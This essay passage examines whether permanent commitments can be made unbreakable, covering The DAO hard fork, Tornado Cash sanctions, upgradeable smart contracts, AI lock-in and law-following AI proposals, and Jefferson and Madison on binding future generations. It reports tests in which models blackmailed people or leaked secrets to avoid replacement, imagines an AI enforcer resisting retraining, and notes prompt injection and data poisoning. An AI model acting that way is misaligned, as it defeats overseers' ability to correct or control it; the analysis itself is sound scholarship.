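A constitutional promise needs a text, someone to interpret it and someone to enforce it. In a smart contract, the text is a computer program, and running the program both determines what the text means and carries it out. The contract is recorded on a blockchain, a list of transactions copied across thousands of independent computers.

1. A programmer uploads the program to the blockchain, where it has a public address and can hold money.
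2. A user sends a payment or an instruction to that address and pays a fee.
3. The computers on the network each run the program. They have the same code and the same ledger, so they reach the same result.
4. The network adds the result to the ledger. No official approves the payment, and no office can reverse it.

In the American appeals court opinion *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) gives the example of a smart contract, or program, that assigns a digital asset to anyone who pays for it in ether, Ethereum's currency. He distinguishes mutable contracts, which some person or group can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove. Whoever manages a mutable contract can make it immutable, but nobody can reverse that step.

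These guarantees cover only actions on the ledger, such as moving ether between accounts. A contract cannot make anyone vacate a house or hold an election.

### The DAO: one theft, two histories

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, from thousands of people who would vote on which projects to finance. Under its terms, the code prevailed over any plain-language description of it.

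Members could take their share out into a new "child" fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker found that the program paid out before it updated its record of what the member still owned, and so collected the same share many times, draining about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, announced the attack that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The code blocked withdrawals from a new child fund for about 27 days, which helped the victims.

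Developers first proposed a software update that would freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transaction, but they dropped it after researchers found a security flaw. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood used the attacker's method to move much of the remaining money to safety. Fortune (2016) explained that no controlling authority could return the rest. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that the old software does not accept. Anyone who refuses the change stays on a separate ledger.

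In *To fork or not to fork*, posted on 15 July 2016, Jeffrey Wilcke, one of Ethereum's lead developers, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. Instead, a vote of coin-holders, weighted by their holdings, would decide whether the most widely used Ethereum program adopted the fork by default. The count came only about a day later. According to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, 87 percent of the vote was in favour, though holders of only a small share of all ether voted.

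The fork took effect on 20 July 2016 at block 1,920,000. It moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen money and what Robin Hood had rescued, into a recovery contract where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Buterin reported that roughly 85 percent of miners, the operators who then added blocks to the ledger, were working on the new version. Investors had already received about 4.5 million ether.

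A minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference" and called the ledger "absolute truth". Supporters worried that a network which had reversed one payment under pressure could reverse others. According to Fortune, critics also complained that influential investors in The DAO had lobbied for the fork and stood to gain from it. By September 2016 the old version's coins were worth a total of $119 million, and the thief still held about 5 percent of them. The foundation committed its resources to the new chain, but it had never opposed others running Ethereum's code, according to Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016).

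The majority changed the record of who owned what, though neither side changed The DAO's program. They could do this because a ledger has force only while people run its software and accept its coins. Developers had more influence than anyone else, since they wrote the update and organised the vote on its default setting, but they could not force anyone to install it. This fits Hart's view that law rests on acceptance. Among the six ways out, the fork most resembles replacement, except that citizens who reject a new constitution can rarely go on living under the old one. The Ethereum minority continued to use the old ledger, on which the commitment counts as kept.

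Bitcoin's rules cap the number of coins at 21 million, but in August 2010 someone exploited a flaw in the software to create more than 184 billion. Within hours, users restored the cap by adopting corrected software and abandoning the version of the ledger that contained the extra coins. The cap has lasted since 2009 because the people who run the software want it, and the code alone would not have preserved it in 2010.

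Agreement on a fork is hard to get. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, which made more than 500,000 ether unusable. In 2018 coin-holders voted down a proposal to restore the money, and the network has not used a fork to refund anyone since 2016.

### Tornado Cash: contracts that no one could alter

Tornado Cash is a set of programs for hiding where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different account. If enough people use the pool, outsiders cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

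The developers uploaded the contracts in 2019 and kept the power to change the pools. They gave up that power in 2020 in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony". More than 1,100 people took part, and at least twenty contracts became immutable. The developers then set up an organisation where holders of a token called TORN could vote only on new projects and optional features.

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions for the United States Treasury, blacklisted Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. A new order in November covered 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer lawfully deal with Tornado Cash's contracts, but the contracts kept operating, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

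Six users sued and lost in the first court. On 26 November 2024 the court of appeals ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could change the pool contracts, remove them or stop others from using them, so nobody could own them. By giving up their power over the pools, the developers had taken them outside this particular law. The court accepted that the government had good reason to pursue the hackers and suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from 1977. The American law firm BCLP pointed out that the reasoning would probably not protect networks whose operators keep some control.

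On 21 March 2025 the U.S. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reported that the Treasury described this as a choice, citing "novel legal and policy issues". The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court that the case was now moot. The plaintiffs wanted a ruling that would outlast a change of policy, and in April the judge held the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

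Governments had more success against the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors asked to retry him on both in October 2026, while Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

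The pool contracts are the strongest example so far of a machine-enforced rule that a powerful government wanted to stop and could not. But a pool hides money only while many people use it, and deposits fell sharply after the sanctions, so a government can partly undermine the service by scaring users away. The contracts also depend on Ethereum, whose users could disable them through a hard fork, as they emptied The DAO's accounts in 2016, but have not done so.

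### Why developers build in a way to change the rules

Most developers who expect to correct mistakes split the contract in two rather than rely on a fork. Users send requests to a proxy, a small program with a fixed address, which passes them to a second program that contains the rules. Whoever controls the proxy can change the rules by pointing it at a new program. The existing code on the ledger stays the same, but the user's next transaction follows the new rules.

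Estimates of how common this is vary widely:

- Ebrahimi and Adams (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, found that 14.2 percent of the 50 million contracts on Ethereum by September 2022 were proxies. But 29.4 percent of the proxies belonged to a type that developers use to make cheap copies of a program, and which normally cannot be upgraded.
- *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) separated the two kinds and classed only 3 percent of 44 million contracts as upgradeable proxies.
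- *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) looked only at contracts with published source code and found proxies among 6.4 percent of 692,369 on Ethereum, but among only 0.4 percent on a rival network, BNB Smart Chain.

The 3 percent figure is the best estimate of the share of contracts that are upgradeable, but it understates their importance. Ebrahimi and Adams found that people use proxies more than other contracts, and that proxy use was still rising at the end of the study. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) excluded contracts mass-produced by other programs and still found 43,650 upgradeable proxy contracts. They held more than 736,000 ether, worth well over $1 billion at the time.

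*A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (Meisami and Bodell, 2023) lists human error, later improvements and newly discovered weaknesses as reasons developers want the power to change a deployed contract. It also mentions the millions of dollars in ether that people have lost in broken contracts. If The DAO had been upgradeable, it could have corrected its payout rule without splitting the whole network.

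Users of an upgradeable contract must trust whoever can change it. *UPC Sentinel* (2025), a later paper from Ebrahimi's group, cites a 2022 study which found that single accounts, or wallets that need several signatures, controlled many upgradeable contracts. Control can also change hands. The study of mass-produced and original contracts found 334 that successive owners had upgraded, so a user who trusted the first owner could end up depending on a stranger. In constitutional terms, an upgradeable contract has an amending power, often held by one person who need not consult anyone.

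### The rules that AI companies write for their models

AI companies also publish rules for machines to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles. These rules are written in ordinary language, and companies rely largely on training to get their models to follow them. Training makes the desired conduct likely but doesn't guarantee it.

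The companies can also rewrite the rules. In January 2026, a week after Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude, Andrew Hall, a political economist who studies constitutional design, argued in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that the document was thoughtful but not a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". He compared the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies depended on him and did not bind his successors. Under the document, Claude must refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall replied that the company could retrain the model to approve of whatever it does.

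Hall's description is fair by the standards of the treaties and edicts in the previous section. Louis XIV could revoke the Edict of Nantes because no one else had a say. A company that controls the text, the training process and the model is in the same position, unless a law or contract binds it.

Hall considered two defences of the companies. The first is that boards and shareholders already restrain them. He answered that a firm with a decisive lead in AI might escape the courts, regulators and competitors that normally restrain corporations. The second is that a company that binds itself will lose to rivals that don't. He suggested promises that take effect only when competitors make the same ones, as in arms control. As a first step, he proposed an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and possibly the power to delay a release by 90 days.

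A good reason to keep the rules open to revision is that their authors will make mistakes, which is also why developers use proxies. Anthropic says it expects to change its constitution. Hall's proposal is compatible with that, because he wants amendments to go through a process that the company does not control alone, which is a much weaker demand than an eternity clause.

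## Would AI enforcement close the ways out?

AI enforcement means having AI systems interpret a commitment and giving them the power to make people comply with it. Such a system could close most of the six ways out, but only if it commanded the police and the army and nobody could retrain it. No government has built one. The argument that it would work is about future technology, and evidence supports only parts of that argument.

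### The argument for lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; republished by the research organisation Forethought in 2023) makes the most detailed case that machines could keep an institution going almost forever. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It defines a feature of the world as locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

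The institution must first preserve what its founders meant. Writing does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. Founders with AGI could discuss borderline cases at length with an AI system until it understood their aims, and then store that system. If scientists had learned to copy human brains into software, the founders could store copies of their own brains.

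Digital storage can be almost free of errors, because a computer can keep several copies and use the version most of them agree on. If each copy of a digit independently has a one-in-100 chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. If the institution also keeps copies in many distant places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act can destroy the record.

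The institution must then carry out those aims. Human officials always want other things too, such as survival and status. AI systems could do all the institution's work, and their makers could test them in simulated crises and perhaps read their reasoning directly. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue an intended goal, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. In their view, human-level systems would be enough, a dominant institution could ban more capable but less reliable rivals, and small differences between the systems' aims and the founders' views might not matter.

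The last step is to prevent disruption. The authors assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than it had possible opponents, and use them to watch every opponent if necessary. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, could be rented for about $10 an hour, and the authors expected the price to fall. Less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

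History seems to count against all this, since no government has lasted anything like so long. The authors reply that the main causes of past instability could disappear:

- *Foreign intervention*: Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies.
- *Ageing and death*: new leaders often want different things from the old ones. AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing.
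- *New technology and social change*: the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would end once people had invented every major technology, and might stop mattering sooner if one group was already dominant.
- *Rebellion*: coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside. Loyal machines would do neither.

The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. The list explains overthrow better than it explains lawful exits, because none of its four causes directly covers a court that interprets a clause so that it no longer has any effect, or two governments that agree to end a treaty.

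The authors are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to give up economic and technological progress could avoid most causes of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and even on a cautious view they put the chance at 20 percent or higher.

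For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's yearly risk of ending must stay below about one in 1.4 million, roughly 50,000 times lower than the 3.6 percent estimated earlier for constitutions. Almost all of that reduction would have to come from controlling people and AI systems, because natural disasters pose a much smaller risk. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the natural risk to human civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate a civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years, and one run by machines could do better because it would not need crops or sunlight.

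*AGI and Lock-in* examines what would be feasible and does not claim that anyone will do it. It accepts that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change. It also does not expect this to be feasible as soon as AGI exists. It treats the steps of its argument about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but is less certain that AI systems would keep the intended aims, because it cannot rule out every source of change.

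### A constitution with its own enforcer

The philosopher William MacAskill applied the argument to constitutions in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to fix a constitution for ever. It would:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
2. give that AGI the means to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases;
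3. store copies of the AGI in several places;
4. regularly reload the original to check whether the working versions, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

The last step is to take interpretation away from living judges. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the American constitution's main advocates, and asking them what they meant.

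MacAskill does not think a world power is essential. A single country could do the same within its borders, though for its constitution to last indefinitely the country would have to become dominant or keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could build a shared treaty into all their police and military machines, if each could verify what the other's machines were designed to do. He thinks progress in reading the internal workings of AI systems makes this possible in principle. He finds it fairly likely that such mechanisms will arise within the lifetimes of people alive today, but he is not confident.

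### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The lawyers O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest kind of AI in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as competently as a human expert, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They say the law should require this above all where agents do government work. As the critique *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the proposal builds on the law for people who act on someone else's behalf. For example, an employee must obey lawful instructions but remains answerable for crimes committed on the employer's orders.

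They worry about losing a safeguard that has often stopped tyrants. A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse on moral grounds or for fear of prosecution once the government changes. An AI agent that cares only about its user's interests, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", has neither reason to refuse. *Liberty by Design* similarly argues that most soldiers would not fire on civilians, but a fully automated army would leave that decision to its commander.

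Law-following agents would protect the law as it stands, including later changes to it, so a lawful amendment would change what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that can look up statutes and judgments, notice when these change and consult lawyers in hard cases, rather than agents with a fixed set of rules written in by engineers.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to governments. Two or more states would agree on a treaty and deploy only AI agents that refuse to violate it. This could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading AI country's promise to share the benefits later. It could also reduce the need for inspections, which states resist because inspectors may learn military secrets.

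The paper leaves open when a state may withdraw from such a treaty and how the parties may amend it. It recommends giving a human court or arbitration panel the final say on what the treaty means, partly so that the agents are not bound forever to the text as first written. The aim is a strong commitment that can still be revised.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

Error-free copying is routine engineering, and computers are already so reliable that designers seldom need special methods for handling errors. There is also evidence that machines can read law, although O'Keefe and colleagues claim only "some reliability" for the systems of 2025.

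Experiments support the concern that AI would be less likely than human officials to refuse improper orders. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI agents, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. This suggests that replacing officials with AI can remove a check on their superiors, but it isn't evidence that an AI system would enforce a constitution against the people who run it.

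In other tests, leading models blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often against direct orders. These results show that a written rule does not reliably control present systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that each agent reason about the treaty before acting, but they considered the agents of 2025 too brittle for this. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that their scheme assumes the machine can recognise an illegal act and decide against it.

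Nobody has shown that an AI system can keep the same aim for decades while it learns, or that one government can verify the aims of another government's AI. Permanence would depend most on these two abilities.

### The six routes, one by one

The table shows how each way out would fare under two kinds of AI enforcement. The first is a founder-bound enforcer like MacAskill's, which commands the police and army and follows only a stored record of the founders' aims. The second is a government staffed by law-following agents, with human judges and legislators still in place. Both columns assume that the machines work as intended. A way out is "closed" if people could not use it even when nearly all of them wanted to, and "narrowed" if using it would take more people or better conditions than before.

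| Way out | People it has depended on | Whom the enforcer replaces | Founder-bound enforcer | Law-following agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step amendment | legislators, and judges and officials who accept the result | judges and officials | closed if the founders barred the first step, otherwise open | open unless a court objects |
| Replacement | leaders and voters, and officials and soldiers who change allegiance | officials and soldiers | closed unless the founders allowed it | narrowed |
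| Reinterpretation | judges, and politicians who appoint them | judges | closed to judges, though the enforcer's own reading may shift | open |
| Hollowing out | officials who stop applying a rule, and a public that tolerates this | officials | narrowed | narrowed |
| Release by consent | the governments of all the parties | nobody | open only if the enforcer accepts their joint decision | open |
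| Overthrow or breach | soldiers, police, rebels and foreign armies | soldiers and police | closed at home, narrowed abroad | narrowed |

In daily life, AI enforcement would affect hollowing out the most. The Turkish court's headscarf ruling lost its effect when university staff stopped turning students away. If a founder-bound AI enforcer had controlled automatic gates instead, the students would have stayed outside however many lecturers wanted them in. But even this enforcer couldn't close the route completely, because some promises need willing people. For example, it couldn't make anyone stand as an opposition candidate, even if it organised the election on time.

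Law-following agents would do less when officials break a commitment by failing to act, because there is no illegal order to refuse. During Joseph Kabila's two-year delay of the Congolese election, such agents would have refused to falsify the voter rolls and might have compiled them faster. They would not have called the election themselves unless the law gave them that power.

Replacing a constitution entirely raises a harder problem. In Hart's theory, a new constitution becomes law when officials accept it. If machines do the officials' work, which constitution counts as law depends on the machines' instructions, and an agent that must "follow the law" needs a rule for identifying the constitution in force. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law might supply one, but most constitutions have nothing like it.

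AI enforcement's effect on reinterpretation depends on whether the AI follows human courts. Proposals for law-following AI generally have it do so, either by obeying actual judgments or by predicting what a court would decide. Agents built this way would have let Hernández run for a second term in Honduras, because the constitutional chamber had allowed it.

Release by consent would remain formally possible but might become rarer. For example, an enforcer that could cheaply guard the Panama Canal's locks against sabotage would have removed one of the United States' main reasons for giving up the Canal Zone.

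### Portugal and Congo-Brazzaville with an enforcer

Suppose Portugal's assembly had given its 1976 constitution and a full record of the debates to an AI enforcer bound by the founders' intentions. When parliament rewrote the list of unamendable principles in 1989, the enforcer would have had to work out whether the founders meant the list itself to be amendable.

The record might not have settled how the enforcer should rule. If it had accepted double revision, as Jorge Miranda did, it could have objected only to parliament taking both steps in a single law, and deputies could have voted again in two stages. If it had sided with Canotilho, it would have treated the law as void and used its control of courts and share registers to keep the nationalised companies in state ownership, however large the majority that wanted to sell them. It would also have had to decide whether the 1988 law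 on selling minority stakes broke the promise of collective ownership.

Congo-Brazzaville's 2002 constitution banned amendments to the presidential term limit but didn't ban replacing the constitution. An AI enforcer that followed the wording would have let the 2015 referendum on a new constitution go ahead. One that followed the purpose could have stopped the vote, on the grounds that a term limit is pointless if the president can escape it by replacing the whole text.

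Law-following agents could have made a difference even if the referendum was lawful. If they had staffed the security forces, they should have refused to shoot peaceful protesters. If they had run the count, they should have refused to falsify it, and the official majority might have been smaller.

The Congolese case also depends on who would have built the enforcer. Sassou Nguesso was already president in 2002. His government would have chosen the engineers and written the instructions, so it could have left itself a way out.

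### If the enforcer's aims change

An AI enforcer has to keep learning about new technologies, new crimes and new ways of evading the rules. Error correction protects its stored data from damage, but it does not prevent correctly processed new information from changing its aims. The designers might be able to keep an AI's goals separate from what it learns, but human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, and an AI's may be too.

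Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. The institution could often reset working systems to a tested state, and use systems that have learned little to check those that have learned a lot. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. If it still could not resolve a question, it could choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its systems away from the arguments that caused the trouble. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical inquiry or technological progress.

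These methods have weaknesses. A fresh copy of an enforcer from 1976 would have no information about 1989, so whoever briefed it would influence its answer. The authors suggest letting some copies help choose the briefings for others, but those copies would need briefing too. Majority voting removes only random errors, as they acknowledge, and copies of one model may well share a mistake. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models that debated a question often moved from a right answer to a wrong one, even when the more competent models were in the majority. Having the copies vote without debating might avoid this, but the institution would lose any benefit of discussion.

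Stagnation is the most convincing remedy, because there is little reason for a system to change when nothing new happens. It is also the hardest to achieve, because the institution would have to stop the whole society from changing. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals.

### When the words are vague

Norway's constitution protects its "spirit", but storing that word exactly would not settle whether a disputed amendment violates it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues from American agency law that any agent with incomplete instructions has to interpret them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats it as an open question how to make AI obey both the letter and the spirit of the law. It also notes that many legal concepts, such as criminal intent, do not apply straightforwardly to machines.

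*AGI and Lock-in* replies that founders could store far more than words. Their AI system would have discussed thousands of cases with them, and one central interpreter could decide the rest so that different parts of the institution did not diverge. This is a good answer if the founders agreed with one another, but often they did not. In 1791, less than three years after the American constitution was ratified, Madison argued that Congress had no power to create a national bank and Hamilton argued that it had. MacAskill's two ghosts would have needed someone else to decide between them.

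Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest making the treaty text more precise. AI agents can read very long documents, so a treaty written for them could include separate rules for individual military bases or for technologies that don't yet exist. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that states may be able to agree only on superficial wording, and that a longer text can contain more contradictions.

An AI enforcer might survive even if its rules were vague, but Bishop Hoadly's warning that the interpreter becomes the real lawgiver would apply to it. The institution could last while the meaning of its promises changed, and no human court could correct it. The rule could still be reinterpreted, but the people living under it would no longer control how.

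### Who can retrain it

Whoever trains an AI enforcer can change what it enforces. A government that can retrain its enforcer is therefore no more bound by the enforced rules than an AI company is by the rules it writes for its own model.

The founders could try to give up this power, as Tornado Cash's developers did when they made their contracts unchangeable. A founder-bound enforcer might also resist retraining in order to keep enforcing the constitution. But the founders could then no longer correct their own errors, including a flaw in the training. Finnveden and colleagues expect a more gradual process, in which a dominant power might first make its institutions stable for a few decades, then extend that period as it became surer of its values and technology. During that time the people in charge could still revise everything.

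Between states, each side could check the other. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions monitoring data centres, verifying that nobody has altered an approved model, and having an independent AI audit the agents' legal judgments at random. States would have to repeat these checks with every new generation of models. The paper also considers requiring agents that help with AI research to build the treaty into their successors, but doubts that governments would allow this, because the agents would need extensive access and authority, which would be dangerous if their aims were wrong.

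The paper also contains a reason to doubt that the promises would be irrevocable. To show that states are legally responsible for their agents, Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that a state will, or should, keep the ability to stop them at any moment. A state with that power could shut down its treaty-following agents and break the treaty using other machines or soldiers, though its partners might notice sooner than they would have without the agents.

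### Attack by rivals

The lock-in argument assumes that the enforcer is dominant, and its conclusion is much weaker without that assumption. An enforcer that controlled only Belgium in 1914 would have faced the same German army. If Germany's entire army had consisted of treaty-following machines, they might have refused to cross the border. But a government planning an invasion would have had good reason to keep some forces outside the scheme. Maas and Olasunkanmi list hidden data centres and deniable private agents among the problems they have not solved.

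Attackers could also subvert the AI enforcer. They can already manipulate AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read or by corrupting the data they learn from. Finnveden and colleagues give cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. A hack that a decentralised world could withstand might do worldwide damage if one system ran everything. Keeping copies of the system in many places protects it against an earthquake, but all the copies may share the same flaw.

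A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, raised a broader doubt. If several undying AI institutions with conflicting values compete, natural selection may decide which values survive, leaving the future no more settled than evolution. MacAskill's paper partly answers this by arguing that several powers could each keep their territory indefinitely if defending it became much easier than attacking it. Whether future weapons will favour defence is unknown.

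### An enforcer that accepts amendments

Founders would not have to close every route. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. It could prevent a revolution and still let the population change the system by voting. An enforcer with those instructions would have accepted Colombia's 2015 constitutional amendment abolishing presidential re-election. It would also have accepted Kagame's amendment in Rwanda, unless it had evidence that the vote was unfair.

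It would be hard to design an AI enforcer that accepts lawful change without helping someone who captures the procedure. In El Salvador, an enforcer told to obey the constitutional court would have kept obeying it after Bukele's Assembly dismissed and replaced the judges in 2021. An enforcer told to judge the dismissals for itself might have kept the old judges in office, but it would then have had final authority over an elected Assembly. The founders would have to choose between these instructions in advance, because after the dismissals the new judges would interpret them.

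## When is it good that permanent commitments can be undone?

Undoing a permanent commitment is good when the commitment wronged people who had no say in it, and bad when a stronger party does it to take back what it promised a weaker one. Politicians and philosophers have argued since the 1780s about whether anyone may bind later generations. Most of their arguments, on both sides, support commitments that are hard to change, but few support commitments that nobody can ever change.

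### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, while he was American minister in Paris, Thomas Jefferson considered whether one generation may bind another. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from a principle he called self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something without owning it. From this principle he calculated how long a commitment can last.

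1. Imagine a whole generation that turns 21 on the same day and dies on the same day 34 years later. On its first day it may borrow for 34 years, but at the age of 54 only for one.
2. Real people are born and die every day, so a real society needs a single term. A commitment ends when a majority of the adults alive at its start have died.
3. Jefferson took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It has 348,417 people over 21, and half of them will be dead after 18 years and 8 months.
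4. Rounded up, this gives 19 years for every debt, law and constitution. Enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson's main target was public debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry" and leaving its successors to pay about 12.5 percent interest forever. He thought the successors would owe nothing.

The number depends on death rates, and the same calculation for a rich country today would give roughly 30 years. Any such term is also arbitrary for individuals, because someone who comes of age the day after a vote must live under the result for almost the full period. Jefferson's argument about repeal is stronger. He wrote that the power to repeal a law does not make an expiry date unnecessary, because in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation protect existing laws even when a majority wants to repeal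 them. If a law expires, those who want to keep it must pass it again.

### The right to correct mistakes

Thomas Paine reached the same conclusion without using arithmetic. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke had cited the English Parliament of 1689, which submitted itself and its "posterities, for ever" to William and Mary. Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament ever had the power to do this, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. The French mathematician Condorcet wanted a convention to review the constitution every twenty years. France's Declaration of Rights of June 1793 stated that one generation cannot subject future ones to its laws. Voters approved the accompanying constitution, but the revolutionary government suspended it before it took effect.

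Two modern scholars defend the power to undo commitments on the grounds that people disagree and make mistakes. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that citizens disagree in good faith even about what rights people have. In his view, majority voting treats them as equals, while an entrenched rule gives extra weight to whichever side won first. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Democracy and Legal Change*, adds that assemblies need the power to correct their mistakes, a power the ancient Athenians prized. She also argues that entrenchment seldom prevents change and mostly shifts the power to make changes to judges. German judges used that power in 1970, when they read new conditions into an amendment on secret surveillance.

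The argument from error has a limit, because a vote to abolish elections may also be a mistake, and later voters could not correct it. Anyone who values the ability to correct mistakes therefore has a reason to protect the institutions that allow it, including from majorities.

### Madison's answer

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison divided the acts of a society into three classes and found a different problem in each.

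A constitution that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision might stir up factions that would not otherwise exist, and the country could be left without a government if the new text was late.

Some laws contain promises that the legislature cannot revoke, such as the terms of a loan. For these laws, Madison rejected Jefferson's principle as well as its consequences. He argued that the living have a natural right only to the unimproved earth, so they owe something for the improvements the dead made. A debt taken on to repel an invader benefits people not yet born, and Madison thought the American debt from the war of independence might be of this kind. He required only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits.

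The last class is ordinary law. If it lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse too. Owners and would-be owners would fight over them, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily.

Madison's alternative was tacit assent, the idea that people who do not object to a law have accepted it. He argued that without tacit assent even majority rule would collapse, because nobody born into a society has expressly agreed to let the majority decide.

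These are good objections to automatic expiry, but they do little to justify eternity clauses. Silence can count as assent only if dissent could have had some effect, and an eternity clause removes the ordinary means of acting on dissent. Madison's rule about burdens and benefits also implies that some inherited obligations are not binding.

Burke supported permanence less than his dispute with Paine suggests, because he opposed sweeping institutions away but accepted repairing them. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, he described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, which gives the living a duty to preserve what they inherited. But he also warned there that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself.

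### Who is tied to the mast?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard image of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On this view, a constitution adopted in a calm moment can protect a people from what it may do in a panic.

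The comparison with Ulysses at the mast fails in three respects. Ulysses bound only himself, while constitution-makers mostly bind other people, including their opponents and people not yet born. Elster came to accept this and withdrew much of the analogy in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses also knew that the song would destroy his judgement, whereas citizens who want to change a constitution may have better reasons than its framers had. Waldron imagines a woman torn between faith and doubt who, on a day of strong faith, locks up her theology books and tells a friend never to return the key. If she later asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking one side of her argument with herself. Finally, Ulysses was bound only temporarily, and his crew untied him once the danger had passed.

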